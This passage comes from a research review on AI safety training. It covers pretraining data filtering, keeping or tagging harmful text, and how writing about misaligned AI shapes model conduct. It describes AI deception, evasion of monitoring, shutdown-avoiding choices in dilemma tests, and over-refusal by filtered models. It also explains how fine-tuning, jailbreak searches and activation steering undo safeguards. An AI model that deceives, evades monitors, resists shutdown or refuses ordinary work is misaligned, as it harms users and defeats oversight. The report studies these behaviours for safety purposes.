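The researchers repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it single steps by imitation. Reinforcement learning then enabled it to solve 57 of 160 oversized circuits within 16 attempts. It had previously failed to solve most of those 57 in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 cases, it also correctly applied a simplification that training had never demonstrated or required.

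*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that knowing the individual operations is not always enough for a model to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (modulo ten). The test was to carry out two to four operations in a row, using both kinds. Before reinforcement learning, some models also imitated 100 or 300 worked examples of such combinations. The table shows first-attempt success before and after reinforcement learning.

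| Taught beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| One operation, plus 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| One operation, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

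Models that performed each operation perfectly still learned nothing from the reward if they never happened to combine the operations. Gemma did learn, apparently because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. It looks like an exception because it solved none of the new problems it was tested on.

Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a model can already do. If it already produces whole solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has only the parts, it may need examples of how to combine them. If it lacks a part, someone has to teach it that part first. The models in the bottom row of the table complicate this account, because they used the second operation inside full solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Testing a skill in isolation can therefore miss a skill that the model uses in context.

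### From skills to values

These experiments trained skills. None of them tried to make a model honest or considerate, so anything they imply about values is an inference.

Sharpening can look like a modest achievement for a skill, because the model could already solve the problem given enough attempts. It matters more for a value, since holding a value is largely a matter of how often the model acts on it. If an assistant asks before acting 12% of the time and training raises that to 96%, the training has done what the developer wanted. The second premise could therefore be true without preventing developers from instilling most of the values they care about, provided the base model sometimes acts on them.

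Short behaviors are probably also easier to learn. A model can go wrong at any step of a 20-step proof, but it can decline to forge a receipt in one sentence. The barrier seems more relevant to agents on long tasks. An agent might have to notice a discrepancy, investigate it, withstand pressure from a manager and then report it, with a reward only at the end. Rewarding intermediate steps would make this easier to learn, but mathematics had a known answer and a list of correct steps, and developers have no such list for honesty. The suppressed model in the study by Clay and colleagues shows how partial credit can mislead. A grader could likewise give an assistant high marks for discussing the reasons to report a fraud, even if the assistant never reports one.

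When a behavior is missing from the base model, training the model to imitate demonstrations is the most dependable way to teach it in these studies. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions scored well above its base model, however many attempts both were allowed. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of one base model on the same dataset, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Within 256 attempts, the imitation-trained copy solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer on four. But in experiments by Bansal and colleagues, imitation lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them about the same.

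Demonstrations also require a person or another model that can produce the behavior. It is easy to demonstrate a polite report of a fraud, but harder to demonstrate good conduct in situations that nobody has faced yet. For those, a value has to carry over from the examples to new cases. These studies come closest to testing this with the circuit simplification that Qwen3-4B found on its own, which closely resembled the ones it had practiced.

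## Removing harmful material from pretraining data

The office log had no reports of the problem by accident, but developers can also create gaps on purpose by deleting documents before pretraining. They usually do this to keep the model from learning something, such as knowledge that would help somebody build a biological weapon, so they hope that later training cannot easily teach it what the data left out. Experiments with filtered data test this directly, because the researchers know what is missing and can compare the filtered model with a similar one trained on the unfiltered data.

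### How filters decide what to delete

The filter that takes the least compute is a word list. It deletes any document that contains a listed word, whatever the context. A list of sexual terms therefore removes sex education as well as pornography.

A classifier can take context into account. It is usually a small model trained on labeled examples to score each document for harmfulness, and developers delete every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text.

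*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Asking a large model to judge each document worked best on a test set of synthetic documents. But adding this judge as a second step after a small classifier slightly raised the trained model's dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. With the small classifier alone, accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on harmless tests.

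Every filter misses some harmful documents and removes some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a biology filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents, although only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. In a collection with 1,000 hazardous documents, such a filter would miss 20 and delete 980, along with about 1,250 harmless ones.

Filters are more likely to delete harmless documents on some subjects than on others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters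 flagged, though the sample deliberately included many cases on which automated systems disagreed. Overfiltering may also waste useful text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large, sufficiently trained models benefit from nominally poor data, though the study concerned low-quality data rather than dangerous data.

Missed documents can undo much of a filter's effect. Shilov and colleagues trained a small network on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the network's Spanish improved quickly. They then tried reserving a small part of the network for Spanish, letting the labeled Spanish stories change only that part, and deleting it after training. Unlabeled Spanish stories also changed mainly the reserved part, so labeling errors did less damage. In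 a model trained on Wikipedia, this method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, but it slowed training by about 6%.

### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data with biology documents that might help someone make a weapon removed.

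The filter first flags documents that contain too many terms from a word list. About 92% of pretraining documents pass this check. The strict version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. A milder version runs a classifier on the flagged midtraining documents and keeps those classified as safe, which reduced the share deleted there to 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

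The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. Their scores on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology did not appear to decline.

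The gap in the filtered models' knowledge withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The best post-training safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much. One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

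However, filtering gave no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage because they could still understand, reason about and apply facts they lacked. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attack that used both further training and a helpful passage.

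O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the filtered models on false information, using biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text taught the models to exploit cues in the questions.

### Removing single tokens

Deleting whole documents is crude because a model can learn from a few words on an otherwise irrelevant page. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents.

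In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove a model's medical ability while keeping its ability in biology. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

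The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had a larger effect on the larger models. At the largest size, the model trained with medical tokens hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

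These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set its threshold low enough to catch nearly all the harmful material, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. They also warn that the trend with size could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

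Rathi and Radford tested whether developers can teach a model how to handle a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. They trained their largest models on examples of refusing medical questions and answering ordinary ones. On new questions, the model with hidden medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

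Token filtering may make it easier to train a model to refuse because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Developers could therefore teach such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but probably not to refuse one branch while discussing another. A model that refuses a subject because it is unfamiliar also hasn't learned why the subject is dangerous, and it might refuse harmless subjects that were rare in its data.

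### How long a gap lasts

How durable filtering appears depends on how researchers measure it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens of further training. The studies differ in subject, model size and filter, but the measure probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs specific facts to answer test questions, which *Deep Ignorance* used.

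In addition to filtering, Glarou and Jaggi then added one step every 50 steps of pretraining to make the model less likely to produce the deleted documents. In the largest model, this raised the amount of medical text needed to close the gap about twentyfold, with little loss of general ability. That amount was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, and every gap they tested closed.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins hurt larger models more, because unfiltered models gained more from size than filtered ones did. Larger models also needed more further training to close the gap, but the amount was still modest.

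Deleting knowledge therefore makes it harder but not impossible for a model to learn it later, at least when someone has suitable text to train on. That text supplies the missing facts, as example answers do in supervised fine-tuning. A reward supplies no facts, so with reinforcement learning alone the model would have to guess them before training could reinforce them.

### Why facts may be easier to remove than tendencies

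Studies have found filtering less effective against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. After safety training, some models pretrained on little toxic text were easier to manipulate than models pretrained on more of it (see the next section). O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain.

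They explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensity. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so deleting those documents can remove it. A propensity such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge. A model that has never seen a particular ten-digit number has one chance in ten billion of guessing it, but an insult takes only a few common words. In reinforcement learning terms, deleting the documents can push a precise fact out of a model's effective support, but an insult stays well within it.

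Rathi and Radford's account of refusal fits this explanation. Their filter left the model unfamiliar with medical words, whereas the words in toxic text also occur in harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. But the evidence comes from comparing studies that used different models, filters and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues present the explanation as speculation.

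Their explanation also combines two properties of knowledge that can occur separately, its precision and its concentration in a few documents. Filtering should also work on a propensity that models learn from a small body of text if concentration is what matters, but not if precision is.

### Deception needs both

Deception is a hard case because it requires both knowledge and a willingness to mislead. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) defines a model as deceptive if it reliably answers a question truthfully in a neutral context but contradicts that answer in another, for example when a user presses for a different one. The table applies the knowledge–propensity explanation to what deception requires.

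| What deception requires | Where a model can learn it | Could a filter remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the truth | Factual text | Yes, but developers want the model to know it |
| Being able to state a falsehood | Almost any text | No |
| A tendency to do so in some situations | Fiction, advertising, politics, ordinary conversation | Probably not |
| Knowing how developers test and monitor AI | A limited set of papers and posts | Probably, for a time |

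Chen and colleagues at Anthropic propose deleting research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, scheming or sabotage by AI. They suggest this might make models less capable of such conduct and less inclined to it. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest removing text about how developers test and monitor models, and expect their results to carry over to such text, but neither group tested its proposal.

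The explanation gives more reason to think that filtering limits what a model can do than that it changes what the model is inclined to do. A model that has never read about monitoring would probably be worse at evading it. But an agent can come across a description of its monitor while it works, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* made good use of information in their prompts. Simple lies don't require knowledge of monitoring. For example, an AI office assistant can falsely tell its manager that the accounts are in order, to please them, without having read any papers on AI.

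The survey *AI Deception* (2025) warns that curating pretraining data to remove deception more broadly is often prohibitively expensive at scale. Doing so could also make an assistant less useful, since it needs to know what falsified accounts look like to notice them.

Filtering might still reduce a model's tendency to deceive if that tendency comes mostly from a small body of writing about AI. A later section covers experiments that test this idea by changing that writing in the pretraining data.

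### Current practice and the censorship objection

Developers publish little about what they delete. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mention filtering for harmful content, but none gives precise details of the method, the amount removed or the effect. OpenAI said it filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

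Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more limited filter for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. The company removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text, and left filters for individual harms to future work. For those harms it relies mainly on post-training, after which Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's tests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Safeguards added in post-training tend to be the easiest to undo with further training, which anyone who downloads the weights can do.

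Another objection is that censors can use filtering too. In *Position* (2026), Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods serve whoever chooses the values. They consider pretraining filtering the hardest form of control to apply, because it requires training a model from scratch, but also the deepest. A model cannot describe an event that is missing from its data unless someone supplies the information later. They cite reports that Chinese companies filter out politically "problematic" material before training, and that the Communist Party's official newspaper has built a corpus of approved text. The effect can also spread unintentionally. Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has already shaped much of the text available in it.

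Ball and Hackemann discuss one reply, that governments have simpler tools, such as banning foreign models, and that courts and laws in democracies limit abuse. This is true, but bans and refusals are visible to users, whereas a model with a gap in its knowledge may answer fluently and wrongly, as some of Rathi and Radford's models did about medicine. The knowledge–propensity explanation gives a further reason for concern, because filtering works well at removing precise facts, such as those about a particular massacre or protest.

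Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, since unsafe models also hurt people. They call for competition between models, better tests for suppressed information, and disclosure of training data and methods, at least to independent auditors. Full public disclosure would be risky for the most dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed, because a collection of everything a filter flags as dangerous would be useful to someone looking for such material. Auditors could check such a collection for political material without making it public.

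## Keeping harmful material in pretraining data

Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on precise facts, and some researchers argue that deleting harmful text can make a bad tendency harder to correct. According to this contrast argument, developers can train a model away from bad conduct only if the model can tell that conduct apart from everything else. For example, if an AI office assistant doesn't internally distinguish insulting a colleague from disagreeing with one, penalizing the insults may produce an assistant that never disagrees.

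### The older worry about toxic text

Earlier researchers mostly worried that toxic text in pretraining data would leave models with a lasting tendency to produce it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five language models the first halves of sentences from the web. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates whether a comment is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Even when the opening was harmless, the models had a 44% to 60% chance, depending on the model, of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The researchers also estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's pretraining data were toxic, although its developers had blocked some offensive sources.

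Further pretraining on non-toxic text lowered GPT-2's toxicity rate for harmless openings from 48% to 23%. Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model can ever fully "forget" the toxic text it has read. If it can't, developers have a strong reason to remove such text before pretraining. But the toxicity classifier, like the filters in the previous section, also flags harmless text, particularly text that mentions minorities or uses African American English.

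### Giving toxicity its own direction

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that adding toxic text to pretraining can make the finished model less toxic. They explain this through the geometry of the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some concepts overlap.

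Take just two of them, toxicity and disagreement, with directions t and d of length 1 and an angle θ between them. To make a reply less toxic, a developer can subtract some amount α of the toxicity direction from the activations h. The amount of disagreement that remains is

(h − αt)·d = h·d − α cos θ

Subtracting 5 units of toxicity also removes 4 units of disagreement if cos θ is 0.8, but only half a unit if cos θ is 0.1.

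Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept. They first measured it in a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as they became more common. They hypothesize that toxicity is such a rare pattern in filtered web text. But space is limited, so giving one concept more room can push others closer together.

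### The 4chan experiment

They then pretrained Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

The researchers tested whether toxicity had its own direction by training probes, which are simple linear classifiers that take only a network's activations as input. They trained one probe for each attention head (a unit that combines information from different words), using statements that people had rated for toxicity. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the hypothesis depends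 on how far the toxicity direction is from other directions, while a probe measures how easily toxicity can be read from the activations.

Next they tried to correct the models in several ways. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which applies the subtraction described above to 30 attention heads while the model generates text. The table shows average toxicity on one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means a less capable model.

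| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Imitation of example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model pretrained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model pretrained without it before correction, but less toxic after every correction. The advantage was large for steering and preference training but under two points for imitation training, the first step in most post-training.

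The last row doesn't fit the geometric explanation well. If the 4chan data had given toxicity a cleaner direction, strong steering should have damaged that model less than the model without 4chan, but it raised the loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28. A rise of 0.61 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 54% of its earlier probability. Comparing different rows makes a stronger case for toxic data. Weak steering left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the other model, and did far less damage. On a second set of prompts, however, strong steering of the model without 4chan gave lower toxicity than weak steering of the 4chan model (13.3 against 20.1).

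Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan in the pretraining data rose to about 10%. At higher shares they became more toxic again, but were still less toxic than the model trained without 4chan. With preference training, the best share was 10% or 15%, depending on the prompts. Li and colleagues don't present 10% as a general rule, and they advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

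General ability changed little. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data and 31.4% with 25%. But random guessing would score 25%, so the model had little ability to lose.

The model trained without 4chan still averaged 41.4 before correction, so it showed toxic behavior despite the filtered data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes something similar in image generators. After a filter removed every training image it judged unsafe, 16.6% of the generated images were still unsafe, apparently because the model combined harmless elements into harmful pictures. The contrast argument is therefore more plausible as a claim that filtered models represent bad conduct poorly than as a claim that they never produce it.

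### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also teach a model about harm without showing it the original text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They used the higher of two classifiers' scores because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. Such classifiers can make odd mistakes. One model they tried cited "potential radiation exposure" when it gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses.

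For pages with scores of 1 to 3, the researchers used recontextualization, rewriting harmful text to keep its information and explain what is wrong with it. One page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with only a note that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and how racism led to them. The researchers rewrote the worst pages, with scores of 4 and 5, as conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. They then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

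Maini and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material, then trained them all as assistants in nearly the same way, including on examples of refusals. At first, almost no harmful requests succeeded against any of the models. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals by accident, and tested them again.

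| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags (explained below) | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model less robust than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen unsafe patterns, so it hadn't learned how to respond to them. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5 points, compared with 10 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. Average scores on nine standard benchmarks hardly changed (42.8% with unfiltered text and 42.9% with every method except tags).

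These results are stronger evidence for adding good responses to harmful content than for keeping the harmful text. Filtering raised the success rate by 5 points, while the added material, much of which demonstrates or explains good conduct, lowered it by almost 24. No model in the table was trained on the original harmful pages together with the refusals and lessons, so we can't tell whether deleting the harmful pages would still matter once a model has been trained on enough good responses.

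A larger experiment by Minder and colleagues comes closer to answering this. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, leaving the harmful documents in but adding short first-person reflections that judged the content against a written constitution. These models resisted jailbreaks better than a model trained without the harmful documents and better than one trained on them without reflections. But the experiment didn't include a model trained with reflections only on harmless documents, so the benefit could have come from the reflections alone.

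### Tagging harmful text

Tagging keeps the original text and labels it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used a classifier to score each sentence and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learns to predict text given its marker, and developers later start every response with the "good" marker.

Suppose 5% of the replies to complaints in a dataset are insults. A model that matches this data and is trained without tags insults 5% of the people who complain. If a classifier tags every reply correctly, the model learns separate distributions for insults and for other replies, and developers can ask for the one without insults. If the classifier misses a fifth of the insults, about 1% of the replies tagged "good" are still insults.

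In Korbak and colleagues' tests on models with 124 million parameters, tagging cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well, but on two of three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method tested. Korbak and colleagues take this as a reason to leave undesirable text in the data. Gehman and colleagues had earlier found tags of little use (the toxicity rate for harmless openings fell from 48% to 44%), but they tagged whole documents and only in a short extra round of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging individual sentences worked much better. Starting early also helped. On a test for leaks of personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth.

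Maini and colleagues adapted the idea by scattering a warning token through harmful passages but not safe ones. As the model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the token. When they introduced the token only while training the model as an assistant, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when they used it from the start of pretraining.

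*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, varied when the whole set of changes began. It compared models trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained on only safe text throughout was the least safe, and models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. With the search procedure that uses the warning token, introducing the changes from the beginning worked best. Early tagging also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from harmful text, as the contrast argument predicts. Models that switched later were trained on less of the added material, but safety didn't simply rise with the amount, so timing seems to matter too.

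### Objections

Other studies found that reducing exposure to toxic text makes models less toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that identifies toxic tokens in the training data and suppresses their influence during training. The method reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with an unmodified model, and up to threefold compared with correction methods such as preference training. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting toxic text before training also made models much less toxic, with almost no effect on other tasks. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering was one of the two best methods against toxicity. These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that models need toxic text, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that some toxic text makes certain corrections work better.

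The evidence for the contrast argument also comes from small models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A larger network has more dimensions, so toxicity might get its own direction without any extra data. It might also learn the concept from fewer examples. Either effect would reduce the benefit of adding toxic text, and nobody has shown where the turning point lies for a large model.

Toxicity is an easy stand-in for values because people can usually recognize an insult from the sentence alone. But a classifier can't tell whether "the accounts are in order" is a lie without knowing about the accounts. Li and colleagues leave traits other than toxicity to future work. The next section discusses a similar pattern that Tice and colleagues see in writing about AI.

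A model trained on more toxic text is also more toxic until someone corrects it. In the 4chan experiment, average toxicity before correction rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on one set of prompts and from 31.2 to 46.1 on the other. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the more toxic version. Li and colleagues didn't test whether their other corrections survive further training. Maini and colleagues tested this for their own models, but those were trained on the worst material mostly in rewritten form.

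Finally, a clear internal representation of harm could make harm easier to bring out. In the two-concept sketch, a developer subtracts αt to make a reply less toxic, and an attacker could add αt to make it more toxic. If toxicity has its own direction, adding αt would do little damage to the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues tested subtraction but not addition. They also tried an attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 82% of the time against the 4chan model and 80% against the model without 4chan. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%, a gap of 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance.

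Tags create a similar risk, since a model that writes politely after a "good" marker has also learned what to write after a "bad" one. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) shows how strongly a model can come to depend on a label. Jia and Wu fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions where a high reward score always appeared beside the right answer. When they moved the score to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer at least 97% of the time, and telling two of them to ignore the score made almost no difference. Without scores, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The study used fine-tuning, but reliable tags in pretraining could plausibly have the same effect. A company that runs its model on its own servers can stop users from entering the "bad" marker or changing the activations,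 but it can't do so once people have downloaded the weights.

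## How descriptions of AI in training text affect AI conduct

The argument's fourth premise is that a model favors behavior that its pretraining data over-represents. The experiments on toxic text tested this with insults, which come mostly from people. But pretraining data also contains novels, news stories and safety research about AI systems that deceive their developers or resist shutdown. If a model learns from such text how an AI behaves, and developers then tell it that it is an AI, it may behave the same way. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where text about misaligned AI makes later AI less aligned.

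### From statements to conduct

A model can pick up a behavior from text that only describes it. In out-of-context learning, a model learns a statement from one kind of text and acts on it in another, even though the prompt doesn't repeat it. If many articles mention that an assistant called Aria answers only in rhyme, a model may rhyme when someone calls it Aria, even if it has never read one of Aria's replies.

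Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, produced an effect of this kind in an invented trading company, where a model decides which of five ships to send on a route. They trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter of seven rules. They trained another copy on documents about dispatchers that maximize profit. Both copies then imitated the same kind of example decisions, 8,192 of them, in which the charter and profit always favored the same ship. When the researchers tested cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the profitable ship 92% of the time. The examples favored neither motive, so the difference must have come from the documents. (Many of the charter documents also showed a model applying the rules, so this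 was not learning from pure description.)

A simple way to picture a base model's alignment prior (its mix of aligned and misaligned behavior in a given role) is as an average over the characters the model has learned from text:

P(misconduct | prompt) = Σₖ P(character k | prompt) × P(misconduct | character k)

Suppose two characters fit the prompt "You are an AI assistant": a loyal helper that misbehaves 5% of the time and a schemer that misbehaves 90% of the time. If the model plays the schemer 40% of the time, it misbehaves 39% of the time overall. If new training text lowers the schemer's share to 5%, the overall rate falls to about 9%, although the model can still play the schemer just as well as before.

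Depending on the prompt, a model might behave well as an assistant and badly in another role. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) relays a warning by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that this problem may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AI, because pretraining text seems to portray that role as much darker.

### Four versions of the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test of self-fulfilling misalignment. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on another 50 billion. The models differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

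- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same kind of text without most of the writing about AI. A word list removed any document that mentioned, for instance, OpenAI or HAL 9000, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This flagged about 9% of pretraining documents, including sober reports on AI ethics.
- The third model read unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that choose a misaligned action. These made up about 1% of its tokens.
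- The fourth read unfiltered text plus the same share of documents about AIs that choose an aligned action.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries. Each document describes an AI in a high-stakes situation and explains what the AI does and why it rejects the alternative.

The test used the 4,174 two-choice dilemmas described at the start of the report, in which the misaligned option would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and recorded which option it picked, averaging over four wordings and both orders of the options. For each of 2,671 dilemmas, they had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook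 on AI safety.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| With misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| With aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, which carried over to dilemmas that no documents covered. Combining them with filtered data lowered the rates only a little further, to about 4% on both sets, so developers who wanted this effect would not have to remove existing writing about AI.

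The case for harm from ordinary writing about AI is weaker. Random answers would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% might reflect confusion more than a leaning towards misconduct. That model was also the most prone to choosing options by their position, which pushes a score towards 50%. In a separate personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues suspect that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to random. This explanation is plausible, but it also shows how hard it is to separate values from understanding in such small models.

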